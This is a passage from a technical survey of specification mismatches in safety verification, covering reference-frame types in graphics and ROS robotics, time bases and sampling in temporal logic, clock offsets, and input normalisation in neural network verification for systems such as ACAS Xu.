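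A wrong transform can still have the right type. One quick test is to compute the determinant of R, which is 1 for every rotation. If an engineer reverses z but forgets to exchange x and y, the determinant is −1 and the matrix is a reflection, which no rotation can produce. However, reversing two axes by mistake leaves the determinant at 1, so the test misses three of the seven possible combinations of reversed axes.

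### Geometry types

Computer graphics has the same problem, because a program describes each object in its own frame and then places them all in a shared world. *Geometry Types for Graphics Programming* (Geisler, Yoon et al., 2020) describes a lighting bug in which the program subtracts a surface position in the object's frame from a lamp position in the world's frame. The picture looks plausible, but the light seems to follow the object as it turns. The flaw is visible only from some angles, and the program never crashes.

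Their language, Gator, prevents such bugs with types that have three parts:

- The reference frame, such as "model" or "world".
- The coordinate scheme, such as Cartesian or spherical coordinates.
- The geometric object, such as a point, a vector or a direction.

The last part matters because graphics programs often store a position as four numbers, so that one matrix can both rotate and shift it. The fourth number is 1 for a point and 0 for a direction. A transform that shifts points by 10 m along x turns the point (1, 0, 0, 1) into (11, 0, 0, 1) but leaves the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) unchanged. If the direction's fourth number were 1, it would shift too, which Geisler and colleagues call a common mistake among novices. Gator sets the fourth number based on the type. It also rejects the sum of two points, because that operation hasn't been defined.

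In Gator, programmers can write "fragPos in world" and the compiler will find a chain of transforms to the world frame. Gator does not check the matrices in that chain, since their values usually change while the program runs. It assumes that any two chains between the same frames give the same result. Testing that assumption could reveal a wrong matrix, just as Allen's checker finds a wrong conversion factor when it conflicts with others. Gator also lets a literal take on any suitable type, so it would accept a height limit typed as bare numbers as belonging to whichever frame the program required.

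These types have not become standard. Dahlström (2026), in *Type-safe(r) model of geometry in 3D graphics*, reviewed several popular programming interfaces for 3D graphics and found that none was designed to prevent geometry errors. His thesis presents a Rust library that uses type labels to rule out many of these errors.

### Results that do not depend on the frame

Types can also guarantee that a result is the same in every frame. *Abstraction and Invariance for Algebraically Indexed Types* (Atkey, Johann and Kennedy, 2013) extended Kennedy's work on units from changes of scale to changes of origin. Each pair of coordinates has a type vec⟨t⟩, where t is how much the coordinates change when the origin moves. A point has index t and a displacement has index 0.

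Suppose a function takes two points with the same index t and returns a point with index t, and the type holds for every possible t. Their theorem then guarantees that

f(v₁ + t, v₂ + t) = f(v₁, v₂) + t

Moving the origin moves the answer by the same amount and changes nothing else. Similarly, a function that computes the area of a triangle from three points can have a type that guarantees the area stays the same wherever the origin is. The proof follows the pattern of Kennedy's scaling theorem, with shifted coordinates in place of rescaled numbers.

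Adding coordinates adds their indices, and subtracting one point from another cancels them, so these types also enforce the usual rules for points and differences.

Similarly, rotating or reflecting the axes does not change the dot product of two vectors. Atkey and colleagues build such facts into the types of geometric operations. They verified the framework and most of their examples in the proof assistant Coq, but had not built a practical programming language.

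These types can catch some sign errors that a unit check misses. Atkey (2016), in *From Parametricity to Conservation Laws, via Noether's Theorem*, uses the example of two particles joined by a spring. The spring's energy, ½k(x₁ − x₂)², depends only on the distance between the particles, so it stays the same if both move by the same amount. Noether's theorem then implies that their total momentum is constant. If a modeller typed ½k(x₁ + x₂)², the units would still be correct, but the type check would fail because the energy would depend on the choice of origin. If the modeller instead reversed the sign of the whole energy term, the modelled spring would push when it should pull, but the check would pass because the formula would still be independent of the origin.

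Rules in a specification are best written in terms of differences where possible. A minimum distance between a drone and a person gives the same result in any frame, as long as both positions are in the same one. A height limit, however, depends on an origin and a direction, so its author has to name the frame.

### PhysFrame

Most robot software has no types for reference frames. Much of it runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which components written by different people exchange messages. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) reports that one robot can have 81 frames, and that questions about transforms are among the ten most common on the ROS developers' forum.

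ROS arranges frames in a tree, and programmers supply a transform for each branch. ROS computes the transform between any two frames by following the tree. In an example with 13 frames, 12 supplied transforms are enough to compute all 156 transforms between frames. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) explains that a tree contains only one path between any two frames, so every conversion is unambiguous. But this also leaves no second path against which to check a faulty transform.

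Programmers can easily misread the names of transforms. ROS developers call the transform with parent frame "map" and child frame "odom" the transform from map to odom, but it converts coordinates from odom to map. Suppose odom's origin lies 5 m along the map's x axis and the axes are parallel. A point at x = 2 m in odom is then at x = 7 m in the map. A programmer who takes the name as the direction of conversion would subtract 5 instead of adding it and get −3 m.

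#### How it infers frames

PhysFrame analyses a project's source code without running it or asking programmers for labels. It works as follows:

1. It divides the project into groups of files that run together, because each group has its own tree of frames.
2. It collects frame names and fixed transforms from the code and from launch files, which list the components to start.
3. It passes frame types from one variable to the next. Two variables in a sum must have the same frame. A transform applies only to data in its child frame and gives a result in its parent frame.
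4. It records each quarter or half turn as a list of the directions in which the axes end up. It treats any other rotation as unknown.
5. It compares the results with ROS conventions. For example, the axes of a robot's body should point forward, left and up, while those of a camera's optical frame should point right, down and forward.

It also looks for habits that nobody has written down, using 12,100 fixed transforms from 2,200 established projects. If a pattern could have occurred n times and did occur e times, its score is

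z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

A pattern that holds in 99 cases out of 100 scores 0.09/0.03 = 3. PhysFrame warns about code that breaks a pattern if the pattern's score is above a threshold the user sets.

#### The mapping bug

Kate and colleagues illustrate the method with code that connects ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from camera images. In ROS, the camera and map frames should have forward-left-up axes, but ORB-SLAM2 uses right-down-forward. A point 2 m ahead of the camera is (2, 0, 0) in ROS and (0, 0, 2) in ORB-SLAM2. A ROS component would interpret (0, 0, 2) as a point 2 m above the camera.

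The code therefore has to convert ROS coordinates to ORB-SLAM2's axes, move from the camera's frame to the map's, and convert back to ROS axes, but it omitted the last step. PhysFrame combined the constant rotation matrices in the code and found that they turn forward-left-up axes into right-down-forward ones. This contradicted the convention for the camera frame, so it reported an error. The corrected code adds the inverse rotations.

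A unit checker would not have caught the error, because the entries in those matrices are dimensionless and the positions are in metres both before and after the conversion. The faulty conversion would also have passed the determinant test, because it is a proper rotation.

#### Results on 180 projects

The team ran PhysFrame on 180 ROS projects from GitHub and inspected each report by hand. It made 190 reports, of which they judged 154 (81%) to be true:

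| Kind of report | Reports | True |
|---|---|---|
| Data published without a frame name | 108 | 92 |
| Transform with a reversed name | 33 | 29 |
| Incorrect transform | 17 | 8 |
| Missing name for a child frame | 12 | 8 |
| Error in the tree of frames | 12 | 12 |
| Sensor with no offset or rotation from the robot's body | 6 | 3 |
| Redundant transform | 2 | 2 |

The 81% figure is too favorable a summary for readers concerned about safety, because most of the true reports concern missing or reversed names, many of which have no effect until somebody reuses the code. For example, one package published satellite positions without a frame name, and a second package that used them assumed the antenna was at the robot's origin, which would give a wrong position for an antenna mounted anywhere else. Only eight true reports were of incorrect transforms like the mapping bug, and more than half of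 the reports in that category were false.

The team sent 52 reports to the developers of projects that had been active in the previous two years and received 18 answers. Developers fixed or acknowledged the problem in 15 cases and declined to act in the other three, either because they did not expect anyone to reuse the code or because they no longer maintained it. None of the 15 cases concerned an incorrect transform.

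PhysFrame can miss errors as well as report false ones. It cannot distinguish a quarter turn in the code that reflects a different axis convention from one that reflects a camera mounted sideways, so it assumes a different convention. Kate and colleagues expect a complete and reliable check to be possible only if future frameworks let programmers declare each variable's frame.

### Frame checks since 2025

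More recent robotics tools let engineers declare frames, but declarations only help if the checker can interpret them. *ECM Contracts* (2026) describes a checker that compares the declared frames and units of robot components before they run together. It converts common names to a standard form and compares them as text. The paper acknowledges that the checker can miss a conflict when a frame has a custom name, and leaves reasoning about the frames themselves to future work. The text comparison would also accept two components that both declare the frame "map" even if z points up in one and down in the other.

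Another approach is to check the running robot against its design. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) lets engineers describe a robot in SysML, a language for modelling systems, and generates a monitor from the description. In its case study of a ground robot, the model declares six frames and five transforms, and the monitor's list of expected items includes all six frames.

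A monitor that only checks that each frame exists would not detect a reversed axis. A team can test for one by placing a marker 1 m in front of the robot's origin, 2 m to the left and 3 m above. In a forward-left-up frame, the marker's coordinates must be (1, 2, 3). Because the three distances differ and none is zero, swapping or reversing any axes changes the coordinates.

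## Time bases, sampling and discrete steps

A time value has meaning only relative to a time base, which consists of the clock that produced the value, the moment when that clock read zero and, in a model that advances in steps, the length of a step. A specification and its model can both use seconds and still differ in any of these.

### Temporal logic over signals and samples

Engineers often write rules about time in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. Three operators matter most for mismatches:

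- "Always p" is true if p holds now and at every later moment.
- "Eventually within 2 s, p" is true if p holds at some moment in the next 2 seconds.
- "Next p" is true if p holds in the state that follows the current one.

Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University apply the operators "always" and "next" to a program whose variable x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. When x is 0, "always x ≥ 0" and "next x = 1" are both true.

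A physical quantity has a value at every instant, so there is no "next" instant. Simulators and sensors, however, produce lists of samples. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, define the meaning of a formula separately for the continuous signal and for its samples. Their logic has no "next", which the table adds for comparison:

| Formula | Over a continuous signal | Over samples |
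|---|---|---|
| Always during the next 2 s, p | p holds at every instant in the 2 s | p holds at every sample in the 2 s |
| Eventually within 2 s, p | p holds at some instant in the 2 s | p holds at some sample in the 2 s |
| Next p | No meaning | p holds at the following sample |

Verifiers have a good reason to prefer samples, because an algorithm can decide every formula of metric temporal logic over discrete steps, but no algorithm can do so over continuous time (Furia and Rossi, 2009, *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*).

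### Deadlines counted in steps

Fainekos and Pappas give each sample a time stamp, so "within 2 s" covers the same period whatever the sampling rate. Many tools count steps instead. Suppose an alarm must sound within 2 s of a fault, and the plant model advances in 100 ms steps. The safety engineer writes the deadline as 20 steps. Later, somebody rebuilds the model with 500 ms steps to speed up the proof, but leaves the specification unchanged. The deadline should now be 4 steps, but it is still 20, which is 10 s, so the verifier will accept an alarm that takes 9 s to sound.

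A unit check won't catch this if both the specification and the model treat a step count as a pure number. A reviewer who looks only at changes to the specification won't catch it either, because the specification hasn't changed.

A minimum duration counted in steps becomes looser as the steps get shorter, whereas a deadline becomes looser as they get longer. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes a logic for rules about the total time that a condition holds. One example rule requires a signal to exceed 1 at four or more sampled points. If the points are one second apart, this is a reasonable way to write "for at least 4 s in total". With half-second steps, four points represent only 2 s. The paper corrects this by replacing a duration τ with τ/δ steps, where δ is the step length, so the rule should require eight points.

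Dividing a time bound by the step length may not give a whole number. Furia and Rossi give the example of 2 time units divided by a step of 0.3, which is 6⅔ steps. To prove a deadline of 2 s, an engineer should round down to 6 steps, or 1.8 s, because 7 steps would allow 2.1 s. To prove a minimum duration, the engineer should round up. The opposite rounding is useful for refuting a rule, because a system that misses the looser deadline also misses the real one.

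*Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) defines a safe gap between two vehicles as at least 6 m, but expresses every time bound as a whole number of "ticks". A requirement that the gap recover within four ticks therefore means 0.4 s if a tick is 100 ms and 4 s if it is one second. It is safer to write the deadline in seconds and have the export tool divide it by the model's actual step length.

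### What happens between samples

Even with the right number of steps, a formula can hold at every sample while the signal violates it between samples. Suppose a tank must always stay at or below 100 °C, and two readings half a second apart are both 99.5 °C. If the temperature reached 100.5 °C in between, the samples still satisfy "always T ≤ 100" even though the tank exceeded the limit.

A formula can also be true of a continuous signal but false of its samples. Furia and Rossi consider the formula "eventually between 2 and 5 time units from now, p" for a signal that keeps switching on and off between samples. An example is a lamp that flashes for 0.2 s in the middle of every second, where p means that the lamp is on. The formula is true of the lamp at every moment, but a sensor that reads it on each whole second always records it as off, so the formula is false of the samples.

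A short time window may contain no samples. Under the definitions of Fainekos and Pappas, an "eventually" formula over an empty window is false and an "always" formula is true. If a valve must stay closed from 2.1 s to 2.4 s after a shutdown, and the model has samples only every half second, the rule passes vacuously, whatever the valve does.

### A safety margin for sampled limits

An engineer who knows how fast a signal can change can calculate how far it may rise between samples. Let two neighbouring samples have the values a and b, let δ be the time between them, and let L be the greatest possible rate of change. At a time t after the first sample, the signal can be no higher than a + Lt, because it has had only t to rise. It can also be no higher than b + L(δ − t), because it must get down to b in the time that remains. A number that is no greater than either of two bounds is no greater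 than their average, so

signal ≤ (a + b)/2 + Lδ/2

If a signal changes at a rate of at most L and is sampled every δ seconds, it cannot exceed a limit between two consecutive samples that are both at least Lδ/2 below that limit. For a tank whose temperature changes by at most 4 °C/s and is sampled every 0.5 s, the margin is 4 × 0.5/2 = 1 °C, so a limit of 100 °C requires samples at or below 99 °C. In the worst case, both samples read 99 °C, and between them the tank warms for 0.25 s, reaches 100 °C and cools again.

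This margin applies to a completed record, in which every gap has a sample on both sides. A monitor on a running system has only the latest reading, and the temperature can rise by Lδ, or 2 °C, before the next one, so the monitor would have to react to any reading above 98 °C.

The rate limit needs a time base too. A limit of 2 °C per step in the model is 4 °C/s with 0.5 s steps but 20 °C/s with 0.1 s steps.

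Fainekos and Pappas extend this reasoning to formulas with several conditions and time windows. They first compute a robustness estimate, the distance between the sampled signal and the nearest values that could change the verdict. They then assume a bound on how far the signal can move in a given time, for example L times the elapsed time. If the signal cannot move as far as the robustness estimate between samples, and every time window contains enough samples, the verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a margin of the same half-step form for controllers, (M + δ₁)τ/2, where τ is the sampling period and M + δ₁ replaces L.

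A margin can keep a safe system from passing. Fainekos and Pappas plot the signal sin t + sin 2t with a sample every 0.2 time units. The signal never rises above about 1.76, so it satisfies a limit of 2. But its slope can be as high as 3, so it can change by up to 0.3 in half a step. With that margin, no sample may exceed 1.7. The samples at t = 0.8 and t = 1 are 1.72 and 1.75, so the test is inconclusive. With samples every 0.1 time units, the margin falls to 0.15 and the signal passes.

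The more serious risk is setting L too low. Fainekos and Pappas mention that engineers can estimate L from recorded values when they have no formula for the signal. If the recording contains no fast changes, the estimate and the margin will both be too low.

### Signals that are either true or false

A rate limit is no use for a fault flag, because the flag jumps between true and false. Furia and Rossi instead require every state of the system to last at least as long as one sampling step, so that no state can come and go between samples. Their main theorem covers "flat" formulas, in which no temporal operator contains another. It has two parts:

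- If a continuous signal satisfies a formula, its samples satisfy a version with the time bounds converted to steps and rounded.
- If the samples satisfy a formula, every sufficiently slow signal that could have produced them satisfies a weaker version, with time windows that differ by about a step at each end.

For the alarm with a 2 s deadline and steps of 100 ms, this gives two tests. If every sample with a fault is followed by an alarm within the next 19 samples, the rule holds in continuous time. The limit is 19 rather than 20 because the fault may have begun just after the previous sample, almost 100 ms before any sample recorded it. If a sample with a fault has no alarm at that sample or any of the next 20, the system breaks the rule. If the alarm first appears at the 20th sample after the fault, the tests can't determine whether the rule holds. With steps of 500 ms, the limits are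 3 and 4 samples instead of 19 and 20.

Shorter steps usually narrow this gap, but Furia and Rossi give an example in which no step length helps. In their system, p is false at first, then becomes true and stays true. The system obviously satisfies the rule that whenever p is true, it is "eventually" true exactly 1 time unit later. But the proof method shortens the window of an "eventually" formula at both ends, and a window of a single instant cannot be shortened, so the proof fails. Replacing "eventually" with "always" does not change the rule's meaning, because the window contains only one instant. The method then widens the window, and the proof succeeds. The result can therefore depend on which of two equivalent formulas the specification uses.

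The samples cannot show whether the signal changes slowly enough for the sampling rate. Samples taken every 100 ms may miss a fault flag that flickers for 20 ms, so the condition needs other evidence, such as a circuit that holds the flag on for at least 100 ms.

The sampling theorem does not by itself solve these problems. It guarantees that samples determine a signal completely if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Furia and Rossi point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to true-or-false signals, because a sudden jump contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Even for a smooth signal, a verifier would have to reconstruct the curve before checking it, because a check of the samples alone could miss a peak between them.

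### Recent work on the gap

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove results for sampled systems but treat the time between samples differently. *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) keeps some information about what happens between samples. It divides time into slices and records which of four patterns each condition follows within a slice, rather than the condition's value at one instant. To keep the slices short enough, the paper suggests that the system should travel less in one slice than the smallest distance between the boundaries of any two regions named in the specification. If those boundaries are 1 m apart and a robot moves at up to 2 m/s, a slice must last less than half a second.

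*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) claims that its step-based logic is equivalent to the continuous one under its Signal Invariance Hypothesis. It criticises the method of Fainekos and Pappas for making strong assumptions about the smoothness of signals. But any such equivalence needs some assumption about how signals behave between samples, because two signals can have identical samples even if only one of them breaks a limit. *Synchronous Observers Revisited*, which uses the same logic to monitor running programs, leaves the relation between the true signal and its samples out of scope.

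A paper may use the words "continuous time" in its title or a theorem without showing that the implemented system satisfies its specification at every instant. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) plans trajectories that satisfy "always" formulas at every point of a dense time grid, up to the accuracy of the numerical integration. This is much better than using a coarse grid, but it is still a check at samples. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), the theorem covers continuous time, but the controller runs in discrete steps. The paper acknowledges that this may affect whether the system satisfies its specification and leaves the problem for future work.

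### Lamport's case against "next"

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected to "next" because a specification usually describes one component of a system, while other components act at the same time. Merz, explaining Lamport's specification language TLA+, notes that one component may act during a step in which another does nothing.

Suppose a specification says that after an operator presses "start", the pump is on in the next state. A model of the pump alone satisfies this. An engineer then adds a data logger to the model, which writes an entry between the button press and the pump's response. This adds a state in which the pump is still off, so the model no longer satisfies the specification, although the pump behaves exactly as before. The model would still satisfy a specification that the pump is eventually on.

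Lamport solved this by requiring that repeating a state any finite number of times never changes whether a formula is true, a property called invariance under stuttering. He introduced it in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983), and in a later note on the paper he called it vital for a specification logic. In *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), he recalled that the first temporal logic for concurrent programs, from 1977, had only the operator "forever" and could not describe programs completely. Other researchers responded by adding operators such as "next" and "until". Lamport kept "forever" as the only basic temporal operator and let formulas describe actions, which are changes from one state to another.

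A deadline of 20 steps fails Lamport's test because it is a chain of 20 "next" operators. If a model repeats each state five times, an alarm that sounded after 10 steps will sound after 50 and miss the deadline. The author can avoid this by making the time in seconds a variable of the model and requiring the alarm before that variable has risen by 2. Repeating a state then leaves the time unchanged, so the verdict stays the same.

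Counting steps is more defensible when the step is part of the design. A digital circuit changes state on the ticks of a clock, and programs in the language Lustre also run in ticks, so a rule about the next tick has a clear meaning. If the rule is about people or machines outside the computer, its author still has to state how long a tick lasts. (Coupled simulators bring in another step length, the interval at which they exchange values.)

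### Clocks with different starting points

Two clocks can count seconds at the same rate and still disagree about the time. Penn State course material shows one instant on 9 September 2020 on several clocks:

| Time scale | Reading |
|---|---|
| Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time | 20:37:04 |
| GPS time | 20:37:22 |
| International Atomic Time (TAI) | 20:37:41 |

UTC occasionally gains a leap second, which keeps it within 0.9 seconds of the time given by the Earth's rotation. According to the U.S. Navy, GPS time began at midnight on 6 January 1980 and has no leap seconds, so the two scales differ by a whole number of seconds. The U.S. Navy's *Leap Seconds* lists the last leap second on 31 December 2016, and Racelogic's *UTC Time Offset* gives the difference as still 18 seconds in May 2026.

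Suppose a rule requires two drones to pass a crossing at least 10 s apart, and both arrive at noon UTC. One records 12:00:00 in UTC and the other records 12:00:18 in GPS time. If a model subtracts these readings without converting them to the same time base, it computes a gap of 18 s and classifies the collision as satisfying the rule.

A rule about a duration avoids this problem if both readings come from the same clock, except when the clock keeps UTC and a leap second falls between the readings. From 23:59:50 UTC on 31 December 2016 to 00:00:10 the next day, 21 seconds passed, but ordinary subtraction gives 20.

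A clock error cut short the first test flight of Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule launched without a crew on 20 December 2019 and was due to dock 25 hours later. According to NASASpaceflight (2019), a problem with the mission clock disrupted the engine burn that should have put the capsule into its orbit, so the team gave up the docking and arranged an early return to Earth.

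According to NASA, its joint investigation with Boeing traced Starliner's timing problem to a coding error. The capsule set its clock from the Atlas V rocket before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, had begun. The rocket sets the correct time for the launch only during that count, so the capsule's software had the wrong mission time after separation and did not carry out the correct manoeuvres.

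A label for the clock might have protected the two drones, because a checker could have rejected the subtraction of a UTC reading from a GPS one. Starliner read the intended clock too early, so a label would not have been enough, and the interface also needed to specify when the rocket's time became valid. The investigation led to 61 corrective and preventive actions for this fault and a second software error, including more realistic end-to-end tests. NASA also decided to review the interface control documents to make sure it knew which data source was definitive for each interface between subsystems.

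## Normalised inputs in neural network verification

A neural network is a function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are fitted to examples by a training program. Training works best when the inputs are small numbers of similar size, so engineers usually rescale them first, which is called normalisation. The distance between two aircraft may be tens of thousands of feet and the angle between their headings a few radians, but after normalisation both are unitless numbers close to zero. The safety rule for the aircraft is still in feet, so somebody has to convert between feet and the network's normalised values.

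### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, consider an ordinary program s that calls a neural network f. An embedding function e turns real-world quantities into network inputs, and an unembedding function u turns the network's outputs back into real-world quantities. The program therefore uses the combination u∘f∘e, which applies e, then f, then u. To prove that the whole system has a safety property Ψ, they look for a property Φ of the combination and a property Ξ of the network alone, and prove three lemmas:

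1. For every function h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)). The program is safe with any component that has the property Φ.
2. For every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e). Any network with the property Ξ has the property Φ once the conversions are added.
3. Ξ(f) holds. The trained network has the property Ξ.

Φ describes quantities in units such as metres, so experts on roads or aircraft can read it. Ξ describes unitless numbers. Proof assistants are well suited to proving Lemma 1, and specialised solvers to proving Lemma 3. The specialised solvers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified purely in a proof assistant has a few hundred.

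Lemma 2 suits neither kind of tool, because the solvers cannot reason about arbitrary computations in e and u, and somebody using a proof assistant would have to write out Ξ by hand, perhaps for tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this step the embedding gap. An error in the step is an interpretation mismatch, because Φ and Ξ then describe different situations in the world.

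Embedding can also create inputs that have no meaning. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 1 or 0. Specifications commonly let such an input take any value from 0 to 1, because this is easier for the solver. The solver may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither yes nor no. This relaxation can cause false alarms but not false proofs, because the interval includes both 0 and 1.

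### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues work through the example of a car on a straight road 6 m wide. A cross-wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the car's position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. At each step the network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the centre of the road, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

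As long as the car is on the road, its readings are within 3.25 m of the centre. The property Φ says that for all such readings

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

With an exact sensor and steady wind, the car's next position would be c + 2x − y, because 2x − y continues its last movement and c corrects it. Sensor errors can change this sum by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m, and the wind can move the car by at most 1 m. The car therefore stays less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, so it does not reach the edge of the road at 3 m.

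The embedding function is (x + 4)/8, which maps positions from −4 m to 4 m onto numbers from 0 to 1. It maps −3.25 m to 0.09375 and 3.25 m to 0.90625. If the network's inputs are a and b, then x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4. The network's output is not rescaled, so Ξ says that for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625

2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25

Few reviewers would recognise a 6 m road in this formula.

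Suppose an engineer converts the input limits correctly but copies the output condition unconverted, as |c + 2a − b| < 1.25. A network that ignores both inputs and always returns −0.5 would satisfy this condition, because 2a − b lies between −0.72 and 1.72. In the real car, this network would change the sideways velocity by 0.5 in the same direction at every step. Starting from rest at the centre, the car would leave the road within five steps, even with no wind. The proof is not vacuous, since many other networks would fail the condition.

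### ACAS Xu

The oldest benchmark for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network receives five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder: a distance, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

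Property 1 concerns an intruder that is slow and far away. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) states it in raw values: if the distance is at least 55,947.691 ft (about 17 km), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The paper notes that the version encoded for the solver Marabou uses normalised values instead. Normalising a score means subtracting 7.51888 and dividing by 373.94992, so the limit of 1,500 becomes 3.991.

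Each input is normalised as (value − mean)/range. If the range is the difference between an input's largest and smallest possible values, every normalised input lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer writes these limits into the file given to the solver, but also copies the minimum distance of 55,947.691 from the design document without normalising it. The first input must then be at least 55,947.691 and at most 1. No input meets both conditions, so the proof is vacuous.

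An output limit left in raw units is harder to detect. If the inputs are correct but the limit on the normalised score is still 1,500, the proof allows a raw score of 1,500 × 373.94992 + 7.51888, or about 561,000. A check for empty input regions would find nothing wrong, because real encounters satisfy the input conditions.

Some properties avoid the problem on the output side. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The output condition only compares scores with each other. If normalisation uses the same mean and range for all five scores, it doesn't change their order, so the condition is the same in either scale.

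### The CAISAR experiment

CAISAR is an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA List that lets people write the normalisation as part of the specification. It converts this arithmetic into extra operations in the network, so the solver receives a larger network with raw inputs and outputs. Alberti and colleagues tested it on the ten ACAS Xu properties, giving each solver a normalised and a raw version of each:

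| Solver | Normalised versions answered | Raw versions answered | What went wrong with the raw versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | 3 crashes |
| maraboupy | 8 | 4 | 6 timeouts, and counterexamples to properties that nnenum proved |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | Does not support an operation that CAISAR adds |

Alberti and colleagues write that the method preserved PyRAT's verdicts on all properties, but PyRAT answered both versions of only two properties. The results from nnenum are better evidence, since it gave the same answer to both versions of seven properties. Its three crashes came from a known bug in the code that reads network files.

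The most worrying results came from maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou. It reported counterexamples to the raw versions of properties 4, 5 and 9, although none should exist. It also reported one for the normalised version of property 10, which Marabou had proved, so normalisation cannot explain all the errors. The cause is unclear, but CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision, and the two versions of Marabou support different operations. A false counterexample is fairly easy to detect by running the network on the reported input and checking the output.

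The timeouts are not an unavoidable cost of normalisation. CAISAR handles each input separately, while solvers work best on large arrays. For simple rescaling, a tool could instead change the weights in the network's first layer. If a neuron computes w·a + k from the normalised input a = (x − m)/r, the same result in terms of the raw input x is

(w/r)·x + (k − w·m/r)

The new network has as many operations as the old one, although rounding may change its results slightly. For the car, m is −4 and r is 8, so the neuron would compute (w/8)·x + k + w/2.

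### What VNN-LIB 2.0 records

Most solvers take a network in the ONNX file format and a property in the VNN-LIB language. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar or type system. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines both for the new version and formalises the standard in the proof assistant Agda.

A specification for ACAS Xu could declare the network's input as `(declare-input X float32 [1,5])`. This gives the input a name, a number format (32-bit floating point) and a shape (one row of five numbers). The type checker rejects references to a sixth number and comparisons between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. The grammar has no field for a unit, for a mean and range, or for the meaning of each position in the array. If an author swapped the positions of the two speeds in property 1, the specification would still pass the type checker, but the solver would check a slow aircraft and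 a fast intruder.

Descriptive names don't solve this, because one name covers all five numbers and the standard doesn't compare it with the names in the ONNX file. If a network has several input arrays, the standard matches them by order, so two arrays with the same format and shape can be swapped without causing an error. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that people wouldn't have to rewrite a specification whenever a tool exported the network with new names.

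Many solvers treat networks as functions on real numbers, although computers run them with rounded ones. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires specification authors who accept this difference to declare it with the type `real`. A similar declaration could state how each input was normalised.

In the meantime, authors can write limits using the original numbers. Assertions in VNN-LIB 2.0 may contain arithmetic, so if the solver supports it, the car's limit can be written as 8·X[0] − 4 ≤ 3.25 instead of X[0] ≤ 0.90625. A reviewer can then see the 3.25 m and check the conversion.

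A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the rule itself, so the file for property 1 must specify a score above the limit. Cordeiro and colleagues note that users of version 1.0 have to do this negation by hand. Forgetting it would usually cause a false alarm, because the solver would report any ordinary input with a low score as a violation.

### The 2026 competition

Solver developers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers accepted both versions of VNN-LIB in 2026. All 24 regular-track benchmarks came in both versions, and four of the six extended-track benchmarks came only in version 2.0. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

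Some of the benchmarks already put more than normalisation inside the network. A power-grid benchmark includes layers that calculate how far a predicted solution violates physical constraints, because VNN-LIB did not support the sines and cosines involved. Another, cersyve, combines a system's dynamics, safety constraints and control policy with the network that certifies its safety. Ordinary solvers can then handle the problem, but they do not check whether the added formulas are correct, so a wrong unit in one of them would become part of the network being verified.

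The competition organisers test counterexamples by running the network on them. The input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output meets its conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they put the counterexample in a separate class, which earns full points but cannot refute another solver's proof. How strict this tolerance is depends on the scale of the output. A difference of 10⁻⁴ in a normalised ACAS Xu score corresponds to 0.037 in the raw score, so the same tolerance on raw scores would be 374 times stricter. Moving the normalisation into a network could therefore change how the organisers classify a borderline counterexample.

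### Three remedies

Vehicle, the tool built by Daggitt and colleagues, lets users state the car's rule in metres and include the normalising function (x + 4)/8, then generates the solver's input automatically. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) explains that the main difficulty is that a VNN-LIB file can refer only to the network's own variables. The compiler therefore has to solve for the specification's variables and replace them with expressions in the network's variables. If a specification feeds the network x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁, the compiler replaces a₀ with (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ with (x₀ − x₁)/2.

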